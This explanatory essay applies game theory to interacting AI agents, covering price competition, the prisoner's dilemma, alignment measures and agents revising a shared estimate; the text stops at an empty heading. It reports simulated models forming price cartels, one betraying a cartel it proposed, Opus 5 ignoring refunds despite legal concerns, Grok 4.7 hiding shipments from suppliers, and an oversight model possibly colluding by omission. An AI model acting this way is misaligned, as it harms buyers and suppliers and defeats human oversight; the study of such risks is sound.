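# How the incentives of interacting AI agents collide, align and change as the agents learn

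## Agents, payoffs and incentives: the terms needed

AI agents now set prices, write code and negotiate for the companies that run them, often alongside agents that work for someone else. An agent here means a program that chooses actions over time in pursuit of an objective. When several agents share a market, a codebase or a resource, the result of each agent's choice depends on what the others choose. Most of the vocabulary for the subject comes from game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices. Economists developed it for firms and bargainers long before anyone applied it to software.

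In the summer of 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, put three language models in charge of rival vending machines in a simulated San Francisco for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street (Vending Times, 2026). Each paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others had agreed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight (Сизов, 2026), and it then lowered its price to $2.14 as well.

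This example uses just two of these sellers. Each seller's *objective* is whatever its instructions or training direct it to achieve. Under the instructions in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-seller test from which the shared street derives, the company will judge the agent solely on its bank balance after one year. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the objective, so payoffs here are in dollars. Posting a price of $2.14 is an action. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the agent may face, such as "charge $2.15 until the rival goes lower, then match the rival".

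Sales in Andon Labs' simulation vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week as well as with price, so the arithmetic is easier to see in a simpler example. Suppose 100 people a day each buy one bottle from the cheaper of two machines, and split evenly when the prices are equal. One seller is deciding whether to cut its price from $2.15 to $2.14.

| What the rival is doing | Daily payoff at $2.15 | Daily payoff at $2.14 | Incentive to cut |
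|---|---|---|---|
| Charging $2.15 | $32.50 | $64.00 | +$31.50 |
| Charging $2.14 | $0 | $32.00 | +$32.00 |
| Charging $2.10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sold out | $65.00 | $64.00 | −$1.00 |

The last column shows the *incentive*, which is the difference in payoff between one available action and another, given what the other agents are doing. If u(a, b) is an agent's payoff when it plays a and the others play b, its incentive to switch from a to a′ is u(a′, b) − u(a, b). The seller wants the same thing in all four rows, but its incentive to cut the price is large in two of them, zero in the third and slightly negative in the fourth. Someone who finds the agent's instructions unchanged has therefore learned rather little about which action now gives it the highest payoff.

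A *best response* is the action or strategy with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If a rival charges $2.15, the best response is $2.14, to which the rival's best response is $2.13, and the undercutting continues until both sellers charge $1.52. Each then earns a dollar a day, and a seller that cut its price by another cent would double its sales but halve its margin, so it would still earn a dollar. This pair of prices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. (Both charging $1.51, or both charging $1.50, would also qualify.) The *deviation gain*, the most an agent could add to its payoff by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs, is $31.50 at the agreed floor and zero at an equilibrium.

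With realistic demand, the equilibrium can rarely be worked out in one's head. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, finds it numerically by starting from random prices and repeatedly replacing each agent's price with its best response to the others. If the prices stop changing, each one is a best response to all the others.

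### The prisoner's dilemma

Reduce the street to two actions, keeping the agreed floor or undercutting it, and it becomes an instance of the best-known game in the field. The usual numbers, as *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* sets them out, are these, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

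Both agents choose at the same time, without knowing the other's move. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. The incentive to defect is therefore 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Because it is positive in both, an agent can know that defecting is better without predicting the other's move. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. An agent that switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, while one that switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 5. Yet both agents would be better off if they both cooperated and earned 3 each. Game theorists call a game a social dilemma when, as here, each agent's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all cooperated.

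The vending payoffs follow the same pattern. A seller who undercuts alone earns $64 a day, and the other earns nothing. Each earns $32.50 if both keep to the price floor and $32 if both undercut. The first round of mutual undercutting therefore costs each seller only 50 cents a day. The large loss comes from repeating that step about sixty times, which a table with two actions doesn't show.

Early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession to see whether real people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium. The two colleagues often cooperated, which the one-round analysis does not predict. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners that gave the game its name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wanted to make the idea accessible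 to an audience of psychologists.

### Repetition and punishment

Sellers on a street meet again tomorrow, and this can reverse the incentive to defect even if the payoffs in the table stay the same. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that another follows, and that the other agent plays "grim trigger": cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects immediately gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, the expected total is 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

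The threat is believable because once both agents expect defection, defecting is each one's best response. A milder strategy, tit for tat, copies the other agent's last move, so it forgives a defector that returns to cooperation. Because of this forgiveness, an agent can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then return to mutual cooperation, earning 5 then 0 instead of 3 then 3. The agent gains nothing from doing this if δ is at least two thirds.

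None of this guarantees restraint, because two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium however long the game lasts. Repetition makes more outcomes possible but does not determine which will occur. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, studied that question with a mathematical model and a computer tournament between strategies. They concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among agents that do not cooperate, do well against many other strategies and, once established, resist being displaced by new ones.

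In theory, the argument fails when the agents know which round is last. Neither agent can punish a defection on the final day, so both defect then. Since both will defect on the final day whatever happens, the threat of punishment can't deter defection the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The vending agents know that their year will end, and Flood and Dresher's players also knew that their game would end. Those players still cooperated often, so the backward argument is a poor guide to how people behave, and there is no strong reason to trust it for language models.

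How a language model competes seems to depend a good deal on the kind of rival it faces. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had a language model run one of two firms that choose how much to produce and invest, in a market whose Nash equilibrium has a price of 1 and a profit of 60. Against a rival that always made the equilibrium choices, the model tried various strategies and drifted to the equilibrium values over 100 periods. Against a rival programmed to best-respond, prices came close to equilibrium. When the rival was a second language model, the price rose gradually and settled in a range above the competitive level. This fits the theory of repeated games, because a rival that never varies its output cannot reward restraint. But the price path alone does not show that either model was responding to a threat, since two cautious sellers with similar habits might produce much the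 same prices.

### Where an agent's objective comes from

A textbook game specifies the payoffs, but someone has to set an AI agent's objective, and usually more than one party does.

A language model agent can get part of its goal from written instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions made it the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits. Instructions may come only partly from a person. In the pricing study *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, each agent's instructions have a fixed part and a part that an optimisation procedure can rewrite.

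Another part comes from training. Developers score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way whatever the present incentive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) offers a suggestive comparison. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games on the shared street. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the same benchmark and never took part. Training is the most likely cause of the difference, but the two models also faced different rivals, and none of the three sellers in Opus 5.5's games colluded. The rejections in Opus 5.5's reasoning are therefore stronger evidence of its disposition than the absence of cartels.

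Nobody writes down everything the user or owner actually wants. A real vending company that asks for profit presumably also wants its customers to get refunds for faulty goods and its managers to stay out of court. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction to maximise the balance conflicted with the law and any ordinary owner's wishes. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty. It also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway. Profit did not strictly require this conduct, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

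*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents faithful to different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge. For example, two vending agents that serve their owners perfectly may still compete for the same customer.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

Agents change their behaviour in response to results, and a language model can do so in two ways. Its *weights* are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into output. Training changes them, and the change persists across conversations until the model is trained again. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, recent messages and the prices of the last few weeks. A model can act quite differently on day 200 than on day 1 because that text has changed,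 even though its weights have not.

The second route is enough for competent trading. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models with no special training for the task earned high profits against standard learning algorithms. Those algorithms set nearly random prices for a long time at first, because they must learn from scratch how much each price earns. When rivals instead followed simple rules for undercutting the latest price, the language models soon learned that posting a high price led the rival to raise its price too.

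What goes into the context can then decide the outcome. When only language models competed, some configurations led to prices near the monopoly level and others to the one-round Nash equilibrium. The low-price configurations gave agents summarised price histories and let them see rivals' prices. This is a little surprising, because under the theory of punishment visible prices should help a cartel. An engineer who shortens a price log to save money may therefore also change how hard the agents compete.

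Agents that learn through their context can retain what they learn for longer by taking notes. A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs gives the agents note-taking and reminder tools to keep track. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. A habit stored in notes lasts as long as the file does, and an operator can read and delete it more easily than a habit that training has spread through the weights.

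### Four ways an incentive can move

If an incentive is a payoff difference given what others are doing, it can change when either the payoffs or the other agents' behaviour changes. The simplest cause is a change in the other agents' behaviour. On the two-seller street, the $31.50 gain from a one-cent cut disappears when the rival drops its price from $2.15 to $2.10. If the rival is also learning, it may have dropped its price because of what the first seller did last week.

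Shared conditions can change even when every agent behaves as before. A hot weekend brings more buyers, which raises the gain from undercutting in proportion. When a fishery is overused or a server is overloaded, each additional unit of use returns less. The agents' own behaviour often causes these changes.

The population of agents can also change, as when an operator replaces one model with another or a seller closes because buyers abandon it. A seller that would profit from proposing a price floor to Opus 5 has much less to gain from proposing one to Opus 5.5, even though no individual agent has learned anything. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors in systems of many agents, including such selection pressures and the feedback loops that arise when agents adapt to one another.

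Finally, someone can change the rewards. For each valid refund claim that an agent ignored, Andon Labs could deduct twice the claim's value from the final balance. Refunding customers would then be more profitable than ignoring them, even though the instruction to maximise that balance had not changed.

In a real market these causes overlap, so a falling price alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible. The difference in the Cournot experiment can be attributed to the rival because only the rival was replaced and the market's parameters stayed the same.

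## What it means for incentives to collide or align

The incentives of two agents collide when what raises one agent's payoff lowers the other's, and they align when the same thing raises both. Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents, so alignment is not a single scale from rivals to teammates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players look like opponents on one measure and partners on another, and they end up with a third of the payoff they could have had.

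### Three measures of alignment

The most obvious measure is *payoff correlation*, which records whether the agents' payoffs rise and fall together across all possible outcomes. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs, the formula is

ρ = Cov(u₁, u₂) / (σ₁σ₂)

where Cov is the covariance, σ is the standard deviation and every outcome counts equally. Agents that always receive the same payoff score 1. In a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, they score −1. The outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma pay (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), which gives a correlation of about −0.69.

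This correlation depends heavily on which outcomes are included. If each agent also had a sabotage action that left both with −10, whatever the other did, the correlation across the nine outcomes would be +0.93. Defecting would still beat cooperating by as much as before.

A second measure ignores the payoffs themselves and looks only at incentives. A game has a *shared potential* if there is one function φ (phi) that records every agent's gain from changing its own action:

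φ(a′, b) − φ(a, b) = uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b) for every agent i

Here a and a′ are two actions of agent i, and b stands for what everyone else does. Game theorists call such a game an exact potential game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) describes it as one in which the players' interests are aligned with a global function. The prisoner's dilemma is an exact potential game, with φ equal to 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. Defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 5 and φ from 0 to 2. Defecting against a defector raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and φ from 2 to 3.

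A game has a potential exactly when the payoff changes of the agents that move sum to zero over every round trip in which agents change their actions one at a time and end where they began. For example, suppose the first agent defects (+2), then the second defects (+1), then the first returns to cooperation (−1), and finally the second does the same (−2). These changes sum to zero, as they must if φ is to return to its starting value. A game with a potential has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises, because at the outcome where φ is highest, no agent can raise φ by changing its own action, and so none can raise its own payoff.

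The remaining measure is whether the agents end up somewhere good. An *efficient equilibrium* is one whose total payoff is as high as the game allows, and the shortfall shows up in the ratio

E = W(a\*) / max W(a), where W = u₁ + u₂ and a\* is the equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this ratio is 2/6. It makes sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit, such as dollars. Candogan and colleagues use Pareto optimality, which doesn't require a common unit. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection falls short by this standard too, since both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

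Three more games show how easily the measures can disagree. In the first, an attacker picks one of two servers to attack and a defender picks one to guard. If they pick the same server, the defender gets 1 and the attacker gets −1. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. In the second, two agents working for the same company each choose a data format. Each agent gets 5 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose different formats.

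In the third game, which economists call the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the agent that named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4. But if both name 100, either can earn 101 by naming 99 instead. The other agent's best response is then 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

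| Game | Payoff correlation | Shared potential | Total at equilibrium | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| Attacker and defender | −1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Data formats | 1 | Yes | 10 or 2 | 10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.99 | No | 4 | 200 |

The attacker and defender waste nothing, because their interests are perfectly opposed and they have nothing to gain jointly. The agents in the traveller's dilemma lose 98% of the payoff available to them, even though their interests are almost identical.

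The prisoner's dilemma shows that agents with a shared potential can still end up worse off. As the agents switch one at a time from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the potential φ rises from 0 to 2 to 3 while their total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2. The potential adds up each agent's own gain from switching but excludes the effect on the other agent.

Competing firms can have a potential as well. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use the example of firms that choose how much to produce when the price falls in a straight line with total output. Take two firms with no costs, outputs q₁ and q₂, and a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂:

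Potential: (12 − q₁)q₁ + (12 − q₂)q₂ − q₁q₂

Joint profit: (12 − q₁)q₁ + (12 − q₂)q₂ − 2q₁q₂

Joint profit and the potential differ only in the last term. Each firm's output lowers the price the other receives, and joint profit includes both of these losses, while the potential includes only one. The potential is highest at the equilibrium, where each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm's profit is 16. Joint profit is highest when each firm makes 3 units, which raises the price to 6 and each firm's profit to 18.

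### A common-interest part and a zero-sum part

Taking a game apart helps to explain why the measures disagree. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives a formula that splits any two-player game into a team game, in which both agents receive (u₁ + u₂)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which the first receives (u₁ − u₂)/2 and the second receives the negative of that. For the prisoner's dilemma the split looks like this:

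| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that defects against a cooperator loses 0.5 in the common-interest part and gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part, for a net incentive of 2. Against a defector, it loses 1.5 and gains 2.5, for a net incentive of 1. The incentive to defect therefore comes entirely from the zero-sum part. The payoff correlation is negative because the zero-sum part has a higher variance across outcomes (3.13) than the common-interest part (0.56).

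The split is useful when agents can sign binding contracts and pay one another. They choose the outcome with the highest common-interest payoff, then make a payment so that each ends up with that payoff plus what the zero-sum part is worth to them when both play it as well as they can. In the prisoner's dilemma the zero-sum part is worth nothing to either player, so each gets 3. The 2011 paper also gives an example of a lopsided game whose best outcome pays 600 to one player and 80 to the other. The zero-sum part is worth 100 to the stronger player, who therefore pays the other 160, leaving them with 440 and 240. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the major bargaining solutions that take threats into account all coincide for two-person games with these payments, so the division is less arbitrary than it may look.

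### Potential, harmonic and non-strategic parts

The same split can mislead as a guide to what agents will do without a contract. Candogan and colleagues give an example in which each of two agents gets 1 for one of its actions and −1 for the other, whatever the other agent does. If the first agent chooses its better action and the second its worse one, the payoffs are 1 and −1. The formula assigns these payoffs entirely to the zero-sum part, which suggests a conflict even though neither agent can affect the other's payoff.

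Their own method begins by drawing the game as a network. Every outcome is a point, and a line joins two outcomes if a single agent can move between them by changing its action. Each line carries an arrow showing how much that agent gains by the move. The prisoner's dilemma is then a square whose arrows, marked 2, 2, 1 and 1, all lead towards mutual defection. The method divides the game in three steps:

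1. For each agent, and for each thing the others might do, take the average payoff over the agent's own actions. This *non-strategic* part depends only on the others, so it cannot affect which action the agent prefers. Subtract it.
2. Find the heights φ that best fit the arrows, as if every arrow pointed uphill. The payoffs that follow from these heights are the *potential* part.
3. Whatever is left runs in circles, and is the *harmonic* part.

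If the other agent cooperates, the two available payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are 3 and 5, with an average of 4. If it defects, they are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Subtracting these averages gives the following:

| Outcome | Non-strategic part | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second defects | 0.5, 4 | −0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
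| Only the first defects | 4, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Both defect | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

There is no harmonic part. The other formula's conflict appears here as each agent's preference for one of its own actions, plus a large side effect on the other agent. Averaged over its own two actions, an agent's payoff is 4 when its partner cooperates and 0.5 when its partner defects, a difference of 3.5. This average benefit depends only on what the partner does, so it gives the agent no reason to cooperate in return.

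The side effect also makes the equilibrium bad. Suppose an insurer pays each agent 3.5 whenever the other one defects. An agent's own action doesn't affect its compensation, so the incentives to defect are still 2 and 1. But mutual defection now pays 4.5 each and mutual cooperation only 3 each. The payoff correlation rises from −0.69 to +0.10, and the equilibrium now has the highest total payoff in the game instead of the lowest, while the potential is unchanged. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that for any game, there is another with the same potential and harmonic parts in which the equilibria without randomisation are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

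This is the main reason they prefer their split. The split separates what drives behaviour from what determines whether that behaviour is good, and it doesn't change when someone adds payments that no agent can influence by its own choice. Its parts also differ in their equilibria, since a potential game always has one without randomisation and a harmonic game almost never does.

The attacker and the defender are in a harmonic game. The attacker gains 2 by moving to the unguarded server, and the defender gains 2 by following. After four moves they are back where they started, with a combined gain of 8. Heights assigned to the outcomes can't rise with every move, because the moves form a loop. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose each server half the time, and Candogan and colleagues show that choosing evenly among all actions is always an equilibrium in a harmonic game. Whether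 agents that learn from experience settle at this equilibrium or keep chasing each other depends on how they learn.

Harmonic and zero-sum games are closely related but not the same. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, point out that some zero-sum games are purely potential games. One example is the zero-sum part of the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent in it does best to defect. The paper also uses a broader definition of harmonic games that attaches weights to the actions. This definition includes every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Under the original definition, rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes is not purely harmonic, because it has a potential part.

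Hwang and Rey-Bellet study games that have the same incentives as both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. Suppose each of two agents can give up $1 so that the other receives $3. Each agent is $1 better off keeping the dollar, whatever the other does. The same would be true in a zero-sum game where each gift moved $1 from giver to receiver, or in a common-interest game where each gift cost both agents $1. Someone who sees the agents refuse to give therefore can't tell whether they are rivals, partners or two agents who would each gain $2 if both gave. To find out, the observer would have to know how each agent's choice affects the other's payoff.

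Candogan's split is better for predicting what agents will do, while the split into common-interest and zero-sum parts is more informative about what they could gain from a contract and how they might divide that gain.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how similar the agents' objectives are and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate, and it covers any outcome that is not Pareto optimal. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that should be competing.

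The data-format game can produce miscoordination, either because the agents choose different formats or because both are stuck with the old one. Hammond and colleagues tested a more dangerous version with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. Both specialised models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a sound rule. The models are several generations old, but more intelligent ones would not necessarily avoid the problem, because it comes from incompatible conventions and a lack of time to communicate.

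Conflict here includes wars and lawsuits, but also the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side bears the other ill will. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing the objective that causes the problem.

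Classifying incentives as colliding or aligned depends on a judgement about what the agents ought to be doing, and we can't make that judgement from the payoffs alone. When two vending agents undercut each other from $2.15 down to $1.52, both would have been better off holding the price. This is a conflict if we consider only the sellers, but for the people buying water the market is working as it should, because competition lowers the price.

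### Who pays when agents agree

If those two sellers keep to $2.15, they earn $65 a day between them instead of $2. Their incentives now seem well aligned, at least while a credible threat of retaliation makes it worthwhile not to undercut each other. But their entire gain comes from the 100 buyers, who pay $63 a day more and had no part in the agreement.

The damage can also exceed the gain. Suppose the two producing firms in the example agree to make 3 units each instead of 4. Their joint profit rises from 32 to 36. Buyers pay 6 instead of 4 for each unit they still buy, and they go without two units they would have bought. Economists measure buyers' gain from trade as the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. This gain falls from 32 to 18, so buyers lose 14 while the firms gain 4.

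None of the three measures captures this, because they include only the agents in the game. An equilibrium can be efficient for the players but bad for everyone else. Adding the buyers' payoffs to W would correct the calculation, but someone first has to decide that the buyers count. Researchers use experiments with pricing algorithms to study how often learning agents reach such outcomes on their own.

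The outsider can also be a person who relies on one AI model to check another. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use such checks, and Hammond and colleagues note that these proposals depend on the two models having different objectives. If the overseer scores well by reporting what a human expects to hear, both models may do best when it leaves out what actually happened. The check becomes less useful as the models' incentives align more closely, so a designer who wants honest oversight has a reason to keep those incentives partly in conflict.

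### Is it enough to align each agent with its own user?

Most research on AI alignment concerns a single system that does what a single person or company wants. It is tempting to think that if every agent were aligned in this way, a world with many agents would take care of itself. The argument needs three premises:

1. Each agent does what its own user wants.
2. If every agent does the best it can for its user, the users do well as a group.
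3. Whatever is good for the users is acceptable to everyone else.

The first is harder to satisfy in a group than it looks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that collusion or bad-faith bargaining can arise from what an agent does while running, even if its user neither asked for it nor knows about it. Dividing up the work can also cause failures. In the experiments of *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a manager agent split a job among sub-agents, and constraints it had not written into the smaller tasks tended to get lost. Reviewing agents often approved work after running only the existing tests. All of these agents served the same client, so the failures came more from missing information than from colliding interests. Still, they suggest that a group can be less faithful to a user than each of its members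 would be alone.

Even if the first premise holds, the second one fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that serves its user faithfully defects, since that is better for the user whatever the other agent does. Two users with faithful agents then get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both agents cooperated. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later which bookings to cancel. This serves the user well, but it stops working if everyone's assistant does it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same structure in agents that share an energy reserve, where each withdrawal meets one agent's needs but the combined withdrawals deplete the reserve.

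Hammond and colleagues go further and state that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" can still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. For example, if the agents in the traveller's dilemma name amounts in cents, and the bonus and penalty shrink from $2 to two cents, their payoffs never differ by more than four cents. An agent still gains by undercutting the other by a cent, so the only equilibrium is still for both to name the lowest amount allowed. The best outcome is for both to name the highest amount, and raising that amount makes the loss at equilibrium arbitrarily large. However, each agent could gain only one cent by deviating from the best outcome, so agents that ignore very small gains would stay there.

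The third premise fails whenever the users are a cartel, or a smaller group whose interests run against those of the public.

The best reply is that the arithmetic is right but capable agents would not be so short-sighted. Both users in a prisoner's dilemma prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so an agent that really served its user would look for a way to get 3, by proposing a contract, finding a mediator or building a reputation. Hammond and colleagues accept much of this, noting that AI systems could search through more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements and act as mediators, and that truly zero-sum situations seem to be rare. They also discuss a less familiar route to cooperation, in which two copies of one model, facing each other once, might each cooperate because they reason that the other will probably choose as they do. Agents that reason this way reject the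 assumption behind every incentive calculated so far, that an agent can change its own action while the other's stays the same.

A sceptic can also point to a gap in the evidence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can produce misaligned groups, but it acknowledges that none of the studies it cites for this established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Every reported failure could therefore be due to ordinary misalignment in the individual agents. This is a fair objection to the experiments, and it means that nobody can yet say how often well-aligned agents fail together. It does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents are assumed to be perfectly faithful.

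The reply is a strong defence of the second premise if agents can make promises that others have reason to believe, because they can then escape the dilemma. Being faithful to a user does not give an agent that ability, but contracts, courts, identity checks and payment systems might. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly argues that the alignment of a population of agents depends on the institutions that govern their dealings as well as on the individual models. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that strategic situations often have several equilibria, and nothing guarantees that separate decisions will lead to a good one.

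The larger problem is that defending the second premise makes the third harder to defend. The same skills that take two users from 1 each to 3 each also let agents hold a price at $2.15. An agent that is very good at finding agreements that benefit its owner will also find those that harm outsiders, unless something other than loyalty to its owner stops it.

One response is to broaden what alignment requires. Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves, but they note that some writers also require its conduct to be good. An agent aligned in this fuller sense would refuse to join a cartel even if its owner stood to profit, much as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' simulation. That may well be the right thing to build, but it is no longer alignment with the agent's own user, and each developer has to decide how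 much weight the agent should give to people who are not paying for it.

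## Collisions over shared work and limited capacity

Agents can get in each other's way because they want one object to be in different states, or because they all need something that is in short supply. If one agent is told to make a company's home page blue and another is told to make it green, they can't both succeed, and adding a second web server wouldn't help. Two agents that need the company's only graphics processor tonight also conflict, but a second processor would let both of them finish.

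### Two agents, one estimate

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, reduce a collision over a shared object to arithmetic. Two agents take turns revising a single estimate, and each moves it part of the way towards its own target. If the estimate is x, an agent with target T replaces it with

x − ηs(x − T)

where s is the strength of the agent's pull and η (eta) is a step size that both agents share. The further the estimate is from an agent's target, the bigger that agent's correction.

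Suppose agent W has a target of 0 and a pull of 1, agent U has a target of 10 and a pull of 3, and the step size is 0.01. From a starting estimate of 5, W subtracts 0.05 and U then adds about 0.15, so the estimate climbs. As it does, W's corrections grow and U's shrink. They balance near 7.5, where W subtracts about 0.075 on each turn and U puts it back. The agents could go on like this for ever. W misses its target by 7.5 and U by only 2.5, because the estimate settles at the average of the two targets, weighted by the pulls:

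(1 × 0 + 3 × 10) / (1 + 3) = 7.5

In the full model the estimate is a list of numbers, and an agent can pull harder in some directions than in others. The agents are small neural networks that the researchers trained to solve linear regression problems step by step, and the examples in each agent's prompt determine its pulls. The matrices S_W and S_U record them. If w\* and u\* are the targets, Δ = u\* − w\* is the gap between them and S = S_W + S_U, then the squared distances by which the agents end up missing are

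W: Δᵀ S_U S⁻² S_U Δ

U: Δᵀ S_W S⁻² S_W Δ

The formulas require S to be invertible, so in every direction at least one agent must pull, and they become exact as the step size approaches zero. For a single number, they give (3/4)² × 10² = 56.25 and (1/4)² × 10² = 6.25, the squares of 7.5 and 2.5. Doubling the gap doubles both misses. If the two agents' pulls lie along the same set of directions, each agent misses by a larger share of the gap in the directions where the other pulls harder. When each agent pulls equally in all directions, both miss by the same amount only if their pulls are equally strong, a condition that Cosentino and colleagues omit.

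Larger steps can turn the standoff into a one-sided win. At a step size of one third, U's correction moves the estimate all the way to 10, whatever W has just done. The estimate then alternates between 10 after U's turn and 6.67 after W's, so U reaches its target every time it moves and W never gets closer than 6.67. An agent that knows the other's target and pulls can cause this deliberately by choosing the examples in its own prompt. When the researchers tried this with their trained networks and with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, the attacker's error fell almost to zero while the victim's levelled off well above zero.

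The standoff depends on both targets staying fixed. If U has no target of its own and wants to help, it can infer W's target from a single move. With a pull of 1 and a step size of 0.01, a drop in the estimate from 7.5 to 7.425 means that W's target is 0. U can then set itself a temporary target that moves the estimate to 0 in one turn.

Cosentino and colleagues say that their results do not directly explain how language models collaborate on writing, reasoning or code. Even the GPT-5-mini runs are weaker evidence than they look, because the model's instructions contained the formula for each correction. The runs show that a language model can do the arithmetic, but not that language models settle disagreements this way.

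The model is also limited in practice because many objects have no intermediate state like 7.5 and because its agents cannot choose how hard to pull. If W could raise its pull from 1 to 3, the estimate would settle at 5. U could then raise its pull from 3 to 9 and bring the estimate back to 7.5. Each increase benefits the agent that makes it, but after both increases the estimate is unchanged and both agents are working harder.

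### One backend, three languages

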